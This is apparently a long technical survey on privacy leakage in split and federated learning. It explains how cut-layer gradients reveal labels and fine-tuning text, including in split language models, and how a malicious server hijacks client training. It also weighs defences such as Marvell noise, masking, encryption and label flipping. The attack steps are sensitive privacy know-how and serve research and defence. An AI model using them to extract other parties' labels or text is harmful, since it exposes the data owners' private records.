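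In split learning, each label is as exposed in a large batch as it would be alone. A federated learning client with a batch of 1,000 examples sends one gradient that combines them all, whereas the same batch in split learning produces a separate gradient row for each example. If the loss is averaged over the batch, each row is 1,000 times smaller, but the recipient knows the batch size and can reverse the scaling.

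### Averaging gradients to save bandwidth

Several parallel split-learning schemes average gradients across clients before sending them, to save bandwidth and computation. This seems to contradict Li and colleagues. *Efficient Parallel Split Learning over Resource-constrained Wireless Edge Networks* (2023) introduces one such scheme, called EPSL.

1. Every client sends the activations and labels for its batch to the server, which runs them all through the upper layers and computes each example's gradient at the last layer.
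2. The server averages the gradient of the first example in every client's batch, then does the same for the second, and so on for a chosen fraction of the batch. Clients with more data count for more.
3. It carries each averaged gradient back to the cut in a single backward pass and broadcasts the result to all clients.
4. It handles the rest of the batch in the usual way, with a separate gradient for each example.

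With 5 clients and 10 examples each, ordinary parallel training produces 50 cut-layer gradients. Averaging the gradients across clients for half of each batch reduces this to 30, and doing so for the whole batch reduces it to 10.

This is an approximation because EPSL averages before the backward pass is finished, while ordinary training finishes the pass for each example and then averages. *Efficient Parallel Split Learning* says that non-linear activation functions such as ReLU make the two orders inequivalent, but that the results may be close because these functions are roughly linear over some ranges. The orders can also give different results in a purely linear model. The clinic's unit was purely linear, and sending −0.3 for both patients still gave −12.6 instead of −17.6, because each gradient has to multiply its own patient's age.

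The loss in accuracy varies widely. With five clients classifying images of skin lesions, EPSL learned about as well as the standard methods, even when it averaged everything. *Split Learning in 6G Edge Networks* (2023) reports an accuracy loss of 0.46%.

Other experiments went worse. Pal, Uniyal and colleagues (2021), in *Server-Side Local Gradient Averaging and Learning Rate Acceleration for Scalable Split Learning*, average at the cut layer itself. On a set of clothing images, they compared averaging over all clients with no averaging:

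| Clients | Accuracy without averaging | Accuracy when all clients are averaged |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.68% | 81.82% |
| 10 | 84.98% | 81.61% |
| 20 | 86.00% | 60.67% |

Averaging gradients across a sample of 15 of the 20 clients gave 86.67%, slightly better than no averaging. So training seems to tolerate averaging over large groups as long as some clients get their own gradients. This is awkward for secure aggregation because the clients outside the group would be unprotected.

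The position of the cut also matters. In *Communication-and-Computation Efficient Split Federated Learning*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2025) broadcast one averaged cut-layer gradient to ten clients that were learning to recognise handwritten digits. After 100 rounds, accuracy was about 95% with the earliest cut they tried, but about 82% when clients held more layers. Averaging therefore works best when clients hold few layers, but Liang and colleagues point out that this is also when the server can most easily reconstruct inputs from the activations.

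None of these schemes hides anything from the server. Secure aggregation prevents whoever adds up the values from seeing them individually, but here the server computes each individual gradient from the activations and labels clients send it, then averages them. The averaging changes what clients see, sometimes for the worse. In ordinary parallel training, a client receives gradients only for its own examples, whereas here it receives an average that depends on other clients' labels.

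Pal and colleagues reported one privacy benefit. They fed the trained model's activations to a decoder that tries to rebuild the original image, and its error rose from 0.2153 without averaging to 0.2759 when all six clients were averaged. The server still receives the activations individually, so this benefit comes from how averaging changes the activations the model learns to produce. The decoder was trained on a different set of images, so a server that trained one for this purpose could do better. Most of the increase came from averaging all the clients, which ruins accuracy when there are 20 of them.

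In the U-shaped form, the clients compute the upper-cut gradients themselves, so they could conceivably apply real masks that let the server learn only the average gradient for each position in the batch. Training would then involve the same kind of approximation as EPSL, and the server would still receive every client's activations. Protecting those requires changing the forward pass too, as in *Secure Forward Aggregation for Vertical Federated Neural Networks* (2022), where the parties mask their cut-layer outputs and add them together.

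## What an observer learns from cut-layer gradients

A party that receives exact cut-layer gradients can often recover nearly every label in the training data while following the protocol. Inputs leak mainly through the activations, which are sent in the opposite direction, although a malicious server can choose the gradients it returns so that inputs are easier to reconstruct from those activations. In language models, leaking the labels is almost the same as leaking the inputs, because the labels are the text itself.

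### How the label gets into the gradient

In the advertising example, the company computes a raw output ℓ for each user and turns it into a probability of purchase, p = 1/(1 + e^(−ℓ)). The cross-entropy loss is −ln p if the user bought and −ln(1 − p) if not. When ℓ rises a little, p rises at the rate p(1 − p), so the loss changes with ℓ at these rates:

- for a buyer: −(1/p) · p(1 − p) = p − 1
- for a non-buyer: (1/(1 − p)) · p(1 − p) = p

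Both rates equal p − y, since y is 1 for a buyer and 0 for a non-buyer. Multiplying by ∇h, the rates at which ℓ changes with each activation, gives the cut-layer gradient, as before:

g = (p − y) · ∇h

The vector ∇h depends on the user's activations and the company's weights. The label, which records whether the user bought anything, affects only the factor that multiplies ∇h.

Suppose the model gives two users the same probability of purchase, 0.1, and ∇h is (3, 4) for both, but only one of them bought the product.

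| | p − y | Cut-layer gradient | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-buyer | 0.1 | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 |
| Buyer | −0.9 | (−2.7, −3.6) | 4.5 |

The buyer's gradient is nine times as long as the non-buyer's and points the opposite way. Training depends on this difference because the model was nearly right about the non-buyer and badly wrong about the buyer.

In practice, inferring the label is harder because the platform knows neither p nor ∇h, and both vary from user to user. Li and colleagues' attacks get around this by comparing gradients with each other.

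### Attacks by length and by direction

The length attack guesses that users with long gradients are buyers. It relies on the length of ∇h being similar for buyers and non-buyers, and on the error p − y usually being larger in magnitude for buyers. Buyers tend to have larger errors because people with no interest in a product never buy it, while interested people buy it only some of the time, so even a good model gives many actual buyers a low probability. Disease prediction often has the same imbalance.

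Li and colleagues measure this kind of attack with the *leak AUC*. The attacker gives every gradient a score, such as its length, and guesses "buyer" above some threshold. The leak AUC is the area under the curve that plots the share of buyers caught against the share of non-buyers wrongly flagged as the threshold varies. It equals the proportion of buyer and non-buyer pairs in which the buyer has the higher score, counting ties as half. If two buyers have gradients of length 4.5 and 0.6, and three non-buyers have 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the buyer's is longer in five of the six pairs, so the leak AUC is 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

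Researchers can compute leak AUC without choosing a threshold, but a real attacker has to choose one. If buyers are rare, an attack with a leak AUC of 0.9 can flag more non-buyers than buyers.

Length is no help when the model gives everyone a probability of 0.5, because the factors are then 0.5 and −0.5. Their signs still differ, and the direction attack uses this. It compares gradients by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. For users a and b,

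cos(gₐ, g_b) = sign(pₐ − yₐ) · sign(p_b − y_b) · cos(∇hₐ, ∇h_b)

The two signs multiply to 1 if the users have the same label and to −1 if they do not. So if the two ∇h vectors always form an acute angle, the cosine is positive for users with the same label and negative for users with different labels. This separates the users into two groups, and the platform can identify the smaller one as the buyers because online advertisements rarely convert more than 30% of users.

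The angle is always acute when the company's part of the model is a single linear unit, because ∇h is then the same list of weights for everyone. With more layers, Li and colleagues still found acute angles throughout training. They attribute this to activation functions that never slope downwards, but negative weights could in principle produce wider angles.

Li and colleagues tested both attacks on Criteo, a dataset of online advertising records, after 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 training steps. Each time, the leak AUC was above 0.9 for the length attack and exactly 1 for the direction attack. The direction test gave the attacker one buyer's gradient from each batch to compare the others with, which is more help than the counting method needs. They chose this generous test so that a defence that passes it will also stop the practical version. They designed such a defence, a noise method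 called Marvell.

### More than two classes

The length attack works only when there are two classes and one is much rarer than the other, as Kariyappa and Qureshi point out in *ExPLoit*. Later attacks have neither restriction, so the length attack is now mainly of historical interest.

With several classes, the label party has one raw output per class. The gradient for these outputs is the list of predicted probabilities, with 1 subtracted from the true class's probability.

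| Example | True class | Predicted probabilities | Gradient for the raw outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | −0.8, 0.3, 0.5 |
| B | 1 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | −0.6, 0.3, 0.3 |
| C | 2 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.2, −0.7, 0.5 |

Some systems for vertically divided data have no upper layers. Each party computes raw outputs, the server adds them up, and every party gets back the gradient of the loss with respect to the sum. The only negative entry in this gradient marks the true class. In *Label Inference Attacks Against Vertical Federated Learning*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues used the signs to recover the labels with 100% accuracy on six datasets.

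Split learning prevents this attack because the gradient reaches the feature party only after passing back through layers whose weights that party does not know. But examples of the same class still tend to produce similar gradients. In the table, the cosine similarity is 0.99 between A and B but −0.14 between A and C, even though the model made identical predictions for A and C. Passing back through the upper layers distorts these angles, so testing is needed to determine how much of the pattern survives.

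Kariyappa and Qureshi show how an honest-but-curious feature party can recover the labels. The attacker stores the activations and gradient for every example. It then creates its own upper layers with random weights, gives each example a random label, and computes the gradients these layers would return. It adjusts the weights and labels together until the computed gradients match the stored ones.

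Matching alone works badly because many wrong combinations of weights and labels produce similar gradients. UnSplit, an earlier attack, used only matching and scored 10.99% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, which is about as well as guessing. ExPLoit adds two requirements. The labels must be definite and agree with the stand-in's predictions, and each class must have roughly its expected share of the examples. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, dropping both requirements cut the accuracy from 94.38% to 20.38%.

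After ten passes through the training data, Kariyappa and Qureshi's attack recovered 99.53% of labels on CIFAR-10 and 80.61% on the harder Tiny-ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 figure is the highest in the published abstract and replaces the 99.96% in their 2021 preprint. These scores measure how well the attack groups examples by class. When the classes are equally common, the attacker also needs one known label from each class to tell which group is which.

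ExPLoit's accuracy depends on how well its stand-in approximates the label party's layers. Those layers change quickly early in training, so one fixed stand-in approximates them poorly, and accuracy on CIFAR-100 was only 30.65% after the first pass. It was 65.74% after ten passes when the label party held more layers, including convolutional ones that the stand-in lacked.

*Clustering Label Inference Attack against Practical Split Learning* (Liu and Lyu, 2022) infers labels by clustering gradients, without the stand-in. The attacker scales every gradient to length 1 and clusters them, starting from one labelled example per class. It assigns each gradient to the nearest cluster centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until the clusters stop changing. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 − 2cos θ, where θ is the angle between them, so nearby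 gradients point in similar directions.

The attack recovered every training label when the cut was at the last layer. It was less reliable when the cut came straight after the first layer:

| Images | Classes | Cut at the last layer | Cut after the first layer | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 100% | 99.9% | 9.9% |
| Clothing | 10 | 100% | 99.5% | 9.9% |
| Dogs and cats | 2 | 100% | 99.0% | 49.7% |
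| Tissue samples, with or without cancer | 2 | 100% | 96.4% | 48.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 100% | 74.5% | 10.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 100% | 22.1% | 0.9% |

An early cut therefore protects labels somewhat on the harder tasks, but hardly at all on the medical one. It also does not help in the U-shaped form, where the server receives gradients from just below the client's last few layers. That is close to the best position for this attack, which works the same way whether the observer is a client or a server.

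The attack recovered all of the CIFAR-100 training labels, even though the model classified only half of new images correctly. A poor model does not protect the labels, because the label party computes each gradient from the true label as well as the prediction. Liu and Lyu advise running the clustering attack at the start of training, because gradients shrink as the model improves and the results on CIFAR-10 and the clothing images then become less steady.

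### Labels from the trained layers

Hiding the gradients would stop all of these attacks, but the feature party might still infer labels from its own half of the model. Training causes the lower layers to produce activations that separate the classes, and the feature party keeps those layers afterwards.

Fu and colleagues turn the attacker's lower layers into a complete classifier. The attacker adds upper layers with random weights, then trains the combined model on a few examples whose labels it knows and many whose labels it does not. An attacking company could, for instance, buy the known labels from its own employees.

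In the CIFAR-10 experiment, two parties each held one half of every image. The attacker knew the labels of 40 of the 50,000 training images and inferred 80.24% of the training labels correctly. On new images, which had produced no gradients, it labeled 62.99% correctly, compared with 82.80% for the complete joint model using both halves.

Most of the attacker's ability to infer labels came from the joint training. With only ten known labels, the attacker correctly labeled 65.54% of the training images, compared with 11.57% when it started from untrained lower layers. On breast tissue images, 70 known labels were enough for an F1 score of 0.76, where 1 would mean no missed cases and no false alarms. The attack was much weaker on Criteo, where it reached 68.28% accuracy on a two-class problem.

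A feature party that departs from the protocol can do somewhat better. Fu and colleagues give it an optimiser that enlarges the party's training steps, so its layers learn faster and the label party's layers depend on them more. On CINIC-10, a larger set of photographs, this raised the accuracy on training images from 72.06% to 78.18%, and the joint model worked as well as before.

Unlike the gradient attacks, this attack can only infer labels that the feature party's data predicts. If a patient has the disease but their records look healthy, the completed model will probably mislabel them. The cut-layer gradient reveals the correct label especially clearly in this case, because the model being trained has a large error on this patient. Hiding the gradients is therefore still worthwhile, even though the trained layers also leak some information.

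Encryption against outsiders stops neither leak, as Yan, Yao and colleagues (2025) note in *LADSG*. A system could block Fu and colleagues' attack only by denying the feature party full use of its own trained layers, for example by keeping their weights encrypted.

### Language models, where the labels are the text

A large language model is trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). The label at each position is the token that follows, so the list of labels is the text without its first token. Clients that fine-tune language models through split learning therefore generally use the U-shaped form, which keeps the labels with the client.

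The server still receives a gradient from the client's last layers. *Gradient Mirage* (Miao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes how an honest-but-curious server can use this gradient to recover the text.

1. The server takes the public version of the model from which the client started and uses its last layers as a stand-in for the client's.
2. It makes up a provisional label for each position, in the form of a probability for every token in the vocabulary.
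3. It runs the activations it sent to the client through the stand-in, and computes the gradient that the provisional labels would have produced.
4. It compares this with the gradient the client sent, adjusts the provisional labels to reduce the difference, and repeats.
5. At the end, it picks the most likely token at each position.

This is gradient matching, as in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, but the problem is much easier. The server already has the activations that entered the client's last layers, so it searches only for labels, not inputs. Each text in a batch also has its own block of gradients, so the texts do not blend together. Valadi and colleagues' doubts about search-based inversion concern image models in federated learning, where the attacker has neither advantage.

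Miao and colleagues ran an existing attack of this type, BiSR, against three models with seven or eight billion parameters, fine-tuned on programming instructions, school mathematics problems and questions about everyday physical tasks. They attacked every 50 steps during 600 steps of training, with eight texts per batch. They scored the results with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of one text appears in the same order in another. With standard training, scores ranged from 0.98 to 1.00, where 1 is a complete match.

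Having a copy of the starting weights helps the server a great deal. ExPLoit has to learn the label party's layers from scratch, whereas this attacker begins with a close approximation. A client that fine-tuned for much longer, or started from private weights, would leave the server with a worse approximation. But most clients start from public models, often supplied by the server. Miao and colleagues propose a defence, also called Gradient Mirage, that sends the server altered gradients that no plausible text would produce.

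### Zeros that exposed the decoys

A gradient can also undo a defence built to protect a different message. *Privacy Failure in Split-LLM Training, The Returned Gradient Nullifies the Decoys* (Politis and Pappas, 2026) examines a system in which a client fine-tunes a small language model with an untrusted cloud server. The client disguises its activations before sending them by compressing them, rotating and shuffling them differently for each request, and adding noise. It also mixes in decoys, so that each message has 32 real rows and 48 fake ones.

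The client computed the loss on the real rows only. Changing a decoy's activations could not change that loss, so the gradient for every decoy was exactly zero. The client sent these gradients to the server unprotected, and the server could identify the real rows by their non-zero gradients. McMahan and colleagues describe the same leak in a footnote, where the non-zero entries of an update identify the words a person typed.

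In each of nine training runs with different random seeds, the zeros correctly separated real rows from decoys in all 4,096 messages examined. The system had nevertheless passed its original privacy evaluation, which tested the activations but left the returned gradient out of what the server could see.

Even when the attacker could tell the real rows from the decoys, it recovered little text. Always guessing the most common token is right 5% to 6% of the time, and an attack using the gradients improved on this by only 0.65 to 1.50 percentage points. With the real rows known, the attacker usually did almost as well using the activations alone. The disguise probably explains much of the difference from Miao and colleagues' near-perfect reconstruction, because it left the server without clean activations to match against. Politis and Pappas also used a different kind of attack, a classifier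 trained to recognise tokens, so their result does not show that gradient matching would fail.

The configuration in those nine runs damaged the model too much to be useful, so Politis and Pappas ran six more with fewer layers in the cloud, where the model's quality was acceptable. The zeros again exposed every decoy. All six runs passed the privacy test when the attacker had only the activations but failed it when the attacker combined them with the gradients.

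In three further runs, the client limited the size of each gradient row and added noise. The server could no longer identify the real rows in any of the 1,024 messages per run, and the model's loss on new text rose by only about 0.01. This stopped the leak the researchers had found, but they did not test several other kinds of attack, including any that combine observations from many training steps.

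### Recovering the inputs

To reconstruct a client's images or records, a server usually starts from the activations. An inversion network, such as the one in *Guarding the Middle*, learns to turn activations back into inputs. Another method searches for an input whose activations match the ones the server received. *What Does the Server See?* (Fan et al., 2026) applies this to trained language models split between a user's device and a server. No gradients cross the cut after training, so protecting gradients would not help.

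A malicious server can make its task easier during training through the gradients it returns. The best-known example is the feature-space hijacking attack, which Khan and Michalas (2025) review in *Oops!... They Stole it Again*. The server first collects data resembling the client's. It then uses this data to train an encoder, which turns images into vectors of the same size as the client's activations, and a decoder, which turns those vectors back into images.

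The server then abandons the task the parties agreed on. It trains another network to distinguish the client's activations from the encoder's outputs, and sends back gradients that train the client's layers to make the two harder to tell apart. The client applies these gradients as usual. Its activations gradually come to resemble the encoder's outputs, and the server's decoder can then turn them into images. Secure aggregation of the client-side weights does not prevent this, because the server carries out the attack through the gradients it sends to the client.

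The client lacks the upper layers, so it cannot compute the correct gradients for comparison. But if it knows its own labels, it can check for the pattern that makes honest gradients leak them. In honest training, gradients for examples with the same label tend to point in similar directions. The hijacking server computes gradients without using the labels, so this pattern should be weak or absent. A client that normally sends labels to the server can also attach wrong ones to a few test examples. An honest server will return unusual gradients for these, but a simple hijacker will not.

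Khan and Michalas say the original attack is detectable because it often visibly disrupts training. A later attack, SplitSpy, was designed to evade detection. The server trains an honest model alongside the malicious one, tries to recognise examples sent to test it, and answers them with gradients that look legitimate.

Other recent attacks do not interfere with training. In PCAT and FORA, the server builds its own substitute for the client's layers, using data similar to the client's, and uses it to learn how to reconstruct inputs from the real activations. The server returns correct gradients throughout, so a client cannot detect the attack by inspecting them. These attacks have largely overtaken hijacking as the main threat to inputs, and a defence against them has to change the activations.

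## Ways to protect the cut layer itself

A defence at the cut must protect two messages, the activations and the gradients, but most published defences cover only one. Cryptographic defences keep training exact or nearly so, but they require more computing time, more traffic or an extra trusted party. Adding noise takes little computation but reduces accuracy.

### Adding up masked activations

When several parties hold different features of the same people, the label party can work with the sum of their activations instead of each party's vector. With only two parties, ordinary secure aggregation would not help, because the label party could subtract its own contribution from the total to recover the other party's. *Secure Forward Aggregation for Vertical Federated Neural Networks* prevents this by hiding the label party's own contribution from it.

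Suppose a hospital holds the diagnoses and one input per patient, and a clinic holds the other inputs. For one patient, the hospital's input is 2, its weight is 3 and the clinic's activation is 7. The clinic picks a secret extra weight of 5 and sends it to the hospital, encrypted so that the hospital can calculate with it but not read it.

1. The hospital computes its visible contribution, 3 · 2 = 6, and its hidden contribution, 5 · 2 = 10, which stays encrypted.
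2. It picks a random number, 4, subtracts it from the encrypted 10 and sends the result to the clinic, which decrypts it and gets 6.
3. The hospital adds the 4 to its visible 6 and gets 10. The clinic adds its 6 to its activation and sends 13.
4. The hospital adds 10 and 13 to get 23, which is (3 + 5) · 2 + 7.

The hospital knows that 6 of the 23 came from its visible weight, but not how much of the other 17 came from the secret weight and how much from the clinic. The secret weight becomes part of the model's starting weights, so nobody has to remove it later.

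The published security argument is that infinitely many masks fit what the hospital sees. This is true for one patient, but the secret weight never changes, so two patients with the same hospital input have the same mask. If a second patient also has an input of 2 and the clinic's activation is 1, the hospital gets 17. This total differs from the first patient's by 6, which is the difference between the clinic's two activations. When the hospital's input is zero, there is no mask.

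In the paper's test, an attack network reconstructed clothing images well from unmasked activations taken after a single layer, but failed on masked ones. The masks therefore make an early cut safer, and an early cut helps accuracy. On a set of newsgroup posts, the masked network cut after one layer reached 83.86% accuracy, about the same as training on pooled data (83.63%), while an ordinary split network with five layers below the cut reached 79.76%. Masking requires encrypted arithmetic in every batch, and the paper gives no timings for it.

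In the backward pass, the label party still sends out a gradient for each example. Because the activations are added together, every party receives the same gradient and can use it to infer labels.

Zaland and colleagues use a rougher form of averaging in U-shaped training. They add noise to the inputs and average the activations of a group of clients before the server's middle layers process them. This raises the error of reconstructed images by up to 50%. However, another server must receive the individual activations to average them, and the method adds no protection for the gradients.

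### Splitting values between two servers

In the secure mode of TL++, Batbaatar and Yoon split each activation between a main server and a helper. For an activation of 5, the client might draw the random number 8, send 8 to the main server and send 5 − 8 = −3 to the helper. Neither recipient can learn anything about the activation from its own number alone.

If the next layer doubles its input, the servers get 16 and −6, which add up to the correct 10. If it applies ReLU, they get 8 and 0, which add up to 8 instead of the correct 5. The method is therefore exact only when the servers' computations on the shares are all linear. Nonlinear layers need extra protocols in which the servers interact; otherwise the result is approximate.

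To keep the computation exact, the servers in Batbaatar and Yoon's image network run only the last layer, which turns 512 activations into ten outputs. The helper sends its partial outputs to the main server, which adds them to its own and compares the resulting predictions with the labels. The main server then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs and sends it to the helper. Both servers backpropagate to the cut layer, and each client adds the two parts of the gradient it receives.

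The main server therefore sees every label and every prediction. In the exact mode, Batbaatar and Yoon's formulas do not support their claim that neither server sees the cut-layer gradient. For a linear layer, that gradient is the output gradient multiplied by the weights, and both servers have these two values. The sharing hides the activations but not this gradient. As printed, each server's "part" is already the whole gradient, so the two parts add up to twice the correct value unless the implementation halves them.

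The clients also recover their gradients in full. This is harmless while the clients own the labels, but if a separate party held the labels, they would be as exposed as before. The two servers can also recover every activation by adding their shares together, so the scheme offers no protection against a company that runs both.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | Traffic per batch |
|---|---|---|
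| Pooled data | 92.03% | |
| TL++ without sharing, early cut | 91.41% | 20.9 MB |
| TL++ with exact sharing, last layer only | 90.93% | 560 MB |
| Ordinary split learning | 78.88% | 17.6 MB |
| Federated learning (FedAvg) | 74.56% | 273 MB |

TL++ does better than ordinary split learning because it mixes examples from all clients in each batch, not because of the sharing. Exact sharing should not affect accuracy, yet at the same late cut the shared runs scored 1.26 points above the unshared ones, so differences of about a point mean little here. The traffic figures are calculations for ten clients and batches of 128. Exact sharing needs so much traffic because a late cut leaves almost the whole model with the clients, which have to synchronise it after every batch.

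### Computing on encrypted gradients

*CURE*, by Kanpak, Shabbir and colleagues, encrypts the gradient. The server holds the records and the lower layers, as the media platform does in the advertising example, and the client holds the labels and the upper layers.

1. The server encrypts its starting weights with the client's public key, so that only the client can read them from then on.
2. It runs the records through the encrypted layers and sends the encrypted activations to the client.
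3. The client decrypts them, computes the loss, adjusts its own layers, and returns the cut-layer gradient in encrypted form.
4. The server uses the encrypted gradient to update weights it cannot read.

An honest-but-curious server sees only ciphertexts and any records it already had, so it learns nothing about the labels unless it can break the encryption. This stops the attacks on gradients. It also stops Fu and colleagues' attack on the trained layers, because the server cannot read its own layers.

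The client, however, sees every activation. This does no harm in Kanpak and colleagues' setting, because the client owns all the data and only rents storage and computing power, for example to handle a large collection of genomes. Two companies with separate data would need further protection, since the label party could use the activations to reconstruct the other company's records.

The encryption allows only addition and multiplication, so a cubic polynomial must replace ReLU. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 97.25% to 97.19% in one network and from 98.95% to 98.76% in another. Kanpak and colleagues obtained these figures by adding simulated encryption errors to ordinary training, which is much faster than training under encryption.

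CURE's main drawback is time. One pass through the digits took 3.17 hours on 40 processor cores with only the first layer encrypted, and 3.79 hours with every layer encrypted. The paper also reports 1.48 seconds per image on 40 cores, which would make a pass through all 60,000 training images take about 25 hours, so the true time may be longer. Offloading work doesn't always save the client time. With a small image network cut after its second layer, the client spent 37 seconds on its share of the work, compared with 23 seconds to train the whole network itself without encryption. CURE is still faster than earlier encrypted systems. On heart recordings, a pass took 5.28 hours on six cores, compared with 20.15 hours for a predecessor.

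Functional encryption lets the owner of encrypted data issue a key that reveals one function of the data and nothing else, such as the weighted sum computed by one unit of the first layer. The server gets that sum unencrypted and can run the later layers at normal speed. But the weights change at every step, so somebody has to keep issuing new keys. A server that learns 30 independent weighted sums of a record with 30 entries can also solve for the record. And since the later layers run unencrypted, the gradients there have no protection.

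### Noise that hides the label

The label party can also deliberately add small errors to the gradients it sends. If the errors average to zero, the feature party's training still moves in the right direction on average, though less steadily.

The direction of the noise matters. In the advertising example, the non-buyer's gradient was (0.3, 0.4) and the buyer's was (−2.7, −3.6), which lie 5 apart on a line through the origin. Noise along this line makes the two hard to tell apart, but noise at right angles to it disturbs training and hides nothing from an observer who knows the line. Li and colleagues tested noise spread evenly over all directions on skin-cancer images, where a gradient has 1,600 entries. Even when the noise's total power was more than 20 times the squared length of the longest gradient, the direction attack still had a leak AUC above 0.9.

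Their own method, Marvell, concentrates the noise along the line between the average gradients of the two classes, and chooses the amounts for each class separately. It tries to minimise the highest leak AUC that any way of scoring the gradients could reach. As this is hard to compute, Marvell instead minimises D, a measure of how much the noisy gradients of the two classes differ (the sum of the two Kullback–Leibler divergences). Li and colleagues prove that, for D below 4,

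highest leak AUC ≤ 1/2 + √D/2 − D/8

Suppose the two gradients above are typical of their classes and the noise along the line has a standard deviation of 10, twice the gap of 5 between them. For bell-shaped noise, D is (5/10)² = 0.25, so no attack on a single gradient can exceed 0.72. The best possible attack reaches only 0.64.

At this relative noise level, the scores of the length and direction attacks on the skin-cancer images fell from nearly 1 to about 0.5. More noise slows training and can leave a worse model. Li and colleagues ran more than 20 training runs per method on each dataset. Marvell almost always leaked less than evenly spread noise for the same performance on new data. A simpler rule, which adds noise along each gradient until all have the same expected length, sometimes did as well, but it has no setting to trade privacy against accuracy.

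Marvell handles only two classes, and its bound covers one gradient at a time. The feature party receives a new noisy gradient for each user on every pass through the data. If a user's true gradient stayed the same for 25 passes, averaging the 25 noisy copies would cut the noise to a fifth and raise the best leak AUC from 0.64 to 0.96. Real gradients change as the model learns, which makes averaging harder. Li and colleagues leave open how much an attacker could gain from old gradients.

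### Gradients that fit no text

A server recovers text from a language model's gradients by searching for the text that would have produced them. Gradient Mirage, a defence by Miao and colleagues, exploits this. The client trains its own last layers on the full text but sends the server a gradient from a different calculation.

1. The client computes a second loss on only about 60% of the tokens. The selection changes from step to step and always mixes tokens that the model finds easy and hard to predict.
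2. It multiplies each selected token's loss by a random number between 1,500 and 2,000.
3. It turns the resulting gradient in a random direction centred on the true one, without changing its length.
4. The server passes the gradient back through its layers as usual, and the client divides what comes back by 1,750 before adjusting its first layers.

The results for programming instructions are below. Text recovered is again the ROUGE-L score. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

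| Model | Text recovered: standard | Text recovered: Mirage | Perplexity: standard | Perplexity: Mirage | Perplexity: only the client's last layers trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1.00 | 0.20 | 4.44 | 4.45 | 4.83 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.99 | 0.10 | 4.73 | 4.82 | 4.96 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 1.00 | 0.07 | 4.38 | 5.30 | 5.44 |

On Llama 3, the protection barely reduced model quality. On DeepSeek, it removed most of the benefit of split training, since the client would have done nearly as well by training only its last layers and sending no gradients. Even on Llama 3, freezing the server's layers raised perplexity by only 0.6% to 1.4%, so training them on the disguised gradients helped little.

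The random turn in step 3 gives a very weak form of differential privacy. At the setting in the table, any output may be up to e⁵¹² times as likely under one true direction as under another 57 degrees away, so the guarantee rules out practically nothing. The main evidence that the method protects the text is that the attacks failed. An attacker who also estimated the scaling scored 0.21, no better than the original attacker. An attacker who guessed which tokens were missing, or combined several passes over the same text, might do better.

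### Randomising the label before training

Under differential privacy, one person's data can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. Li and colleagues do not use it for split learning because its usual form hides who took part, which the feature party already knows. But *Evaluating Privacy Leakage in Split Learning* (Qiu, Leontiadis and colleagues, 2023) applies it to both the gradients and the labels.

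In their system, a server runs the lower layers on features such as product data, and a user's phone runs the upper layers with the label and some private features. The server is honest-but-curious and knows the phone's weights. It tries every combination of private features and label, computes the gradient each would produce, and picks the combination whose gradient is closest to the one the phone sent. Without a defence, this attack recovered every label in three datasets.

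Qiu and colleagues first limit the length of each gradient and add evenly spread noise with a standard deviation of one hundredth of that limit. The model's AUC fell by at most 0.01, and the attack mostly failed, guessing "no click" for everyone on the advertising data. But they give no ε for this noise, which is far too small for a useful privacy guarantee. Their attack looks for a nearly exact match, so small errors disrupt it. Li and colleagues' direction attack still worked against evenly spread noise more than ten times as strong per entry, relative to the longest gradient, so their caution looks justified on this half of the disagreement.

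Flipping labels is different. Before training, the label holder replaces each yes-or-no label with its opposite with probability

1/(e^ε + 1)

For ε = 2.2, the chance of flipping a label is 10%. A buyer is therefore labelled "buyer" with probability 0.9 and a non-buyer with probability 0.1, a ratio of 9, or about e^2.2. Training uses only the randomised label, so nothing the observer sees later, including exact gradients, can multiply the odds that this person is a buyer by more than 9 on account of their label. This holds even if the observer knows whose gradient it is, because the guarantee covers the label's value, not whether the person took part. Li and colleagues also set aside label differential privacy as a measure for their problem, but their argument about participation does not apply to labels randomised in this way.

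| | No flipping | 1% flipped (ε = 4.6) | 10% flipped (ε = 2.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels the attack recovers | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Model AUC, bank marketing | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Model AUC, income | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Model AUC, advertising | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.62 |

The first row shows how the guarantee works. The gradients still revealed every label used in training, but 10% of those labels were false because they had been flipped.

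Flipping 10% of labels leaves 90% correct, but when positive labels are rare, it protects them more and harms the model more than that figure would lead you to expect. In the advertising data, about 5% of users clicked, or 50 in every 1,000. Flipping 10% of those 1,000 labels leaves 45 of the clickers marked as clickers, along with 95 users who did not click. An observer who reads a "clicked" label with certainty is therefore right about the user only 32% of the time. The model also trains on these labels, and its AUC fell from 0.66 to 0.62, a loss of a quarter of its advantage over guessing.

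The label holder must flip each label once and reuse the result. With a fresh flip on every pass, an observer could take a majority vote, and after ten passes the guarantee would weaken from ε = 2.2 to ε = 22. Flipping also doesn't protect the other private data on the phone. In Qiu and colleagues' tests, the attack recovered those features about as well as it did without flipping. The finished model can also still predict a person's label from their features, using what it learned from everyone else.

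## What a single summed update still reveals

In ordinary federated learning with secure aggregation, every message computed from private data enters the sum, so an honest-but-curious server sees one total per round. On average, this total reveals little about any one client, and less as more clients join. But a server that has narrowed a client's update down to two candidates can often tell which one the client sent. Recent attacks also recover complete training examples from sums of a hundred or more updates, if the model has a suitable structure.

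### Many clients make one large batch

Let N clients start from the same weights and each compute one gradient, averaged over a batch of B examples. In the sum, every example's gradient appears once, divided by B:

sum of the N updates = (1/B) · (sum of all N·B gradients) = N · (average of all N·B gradients)

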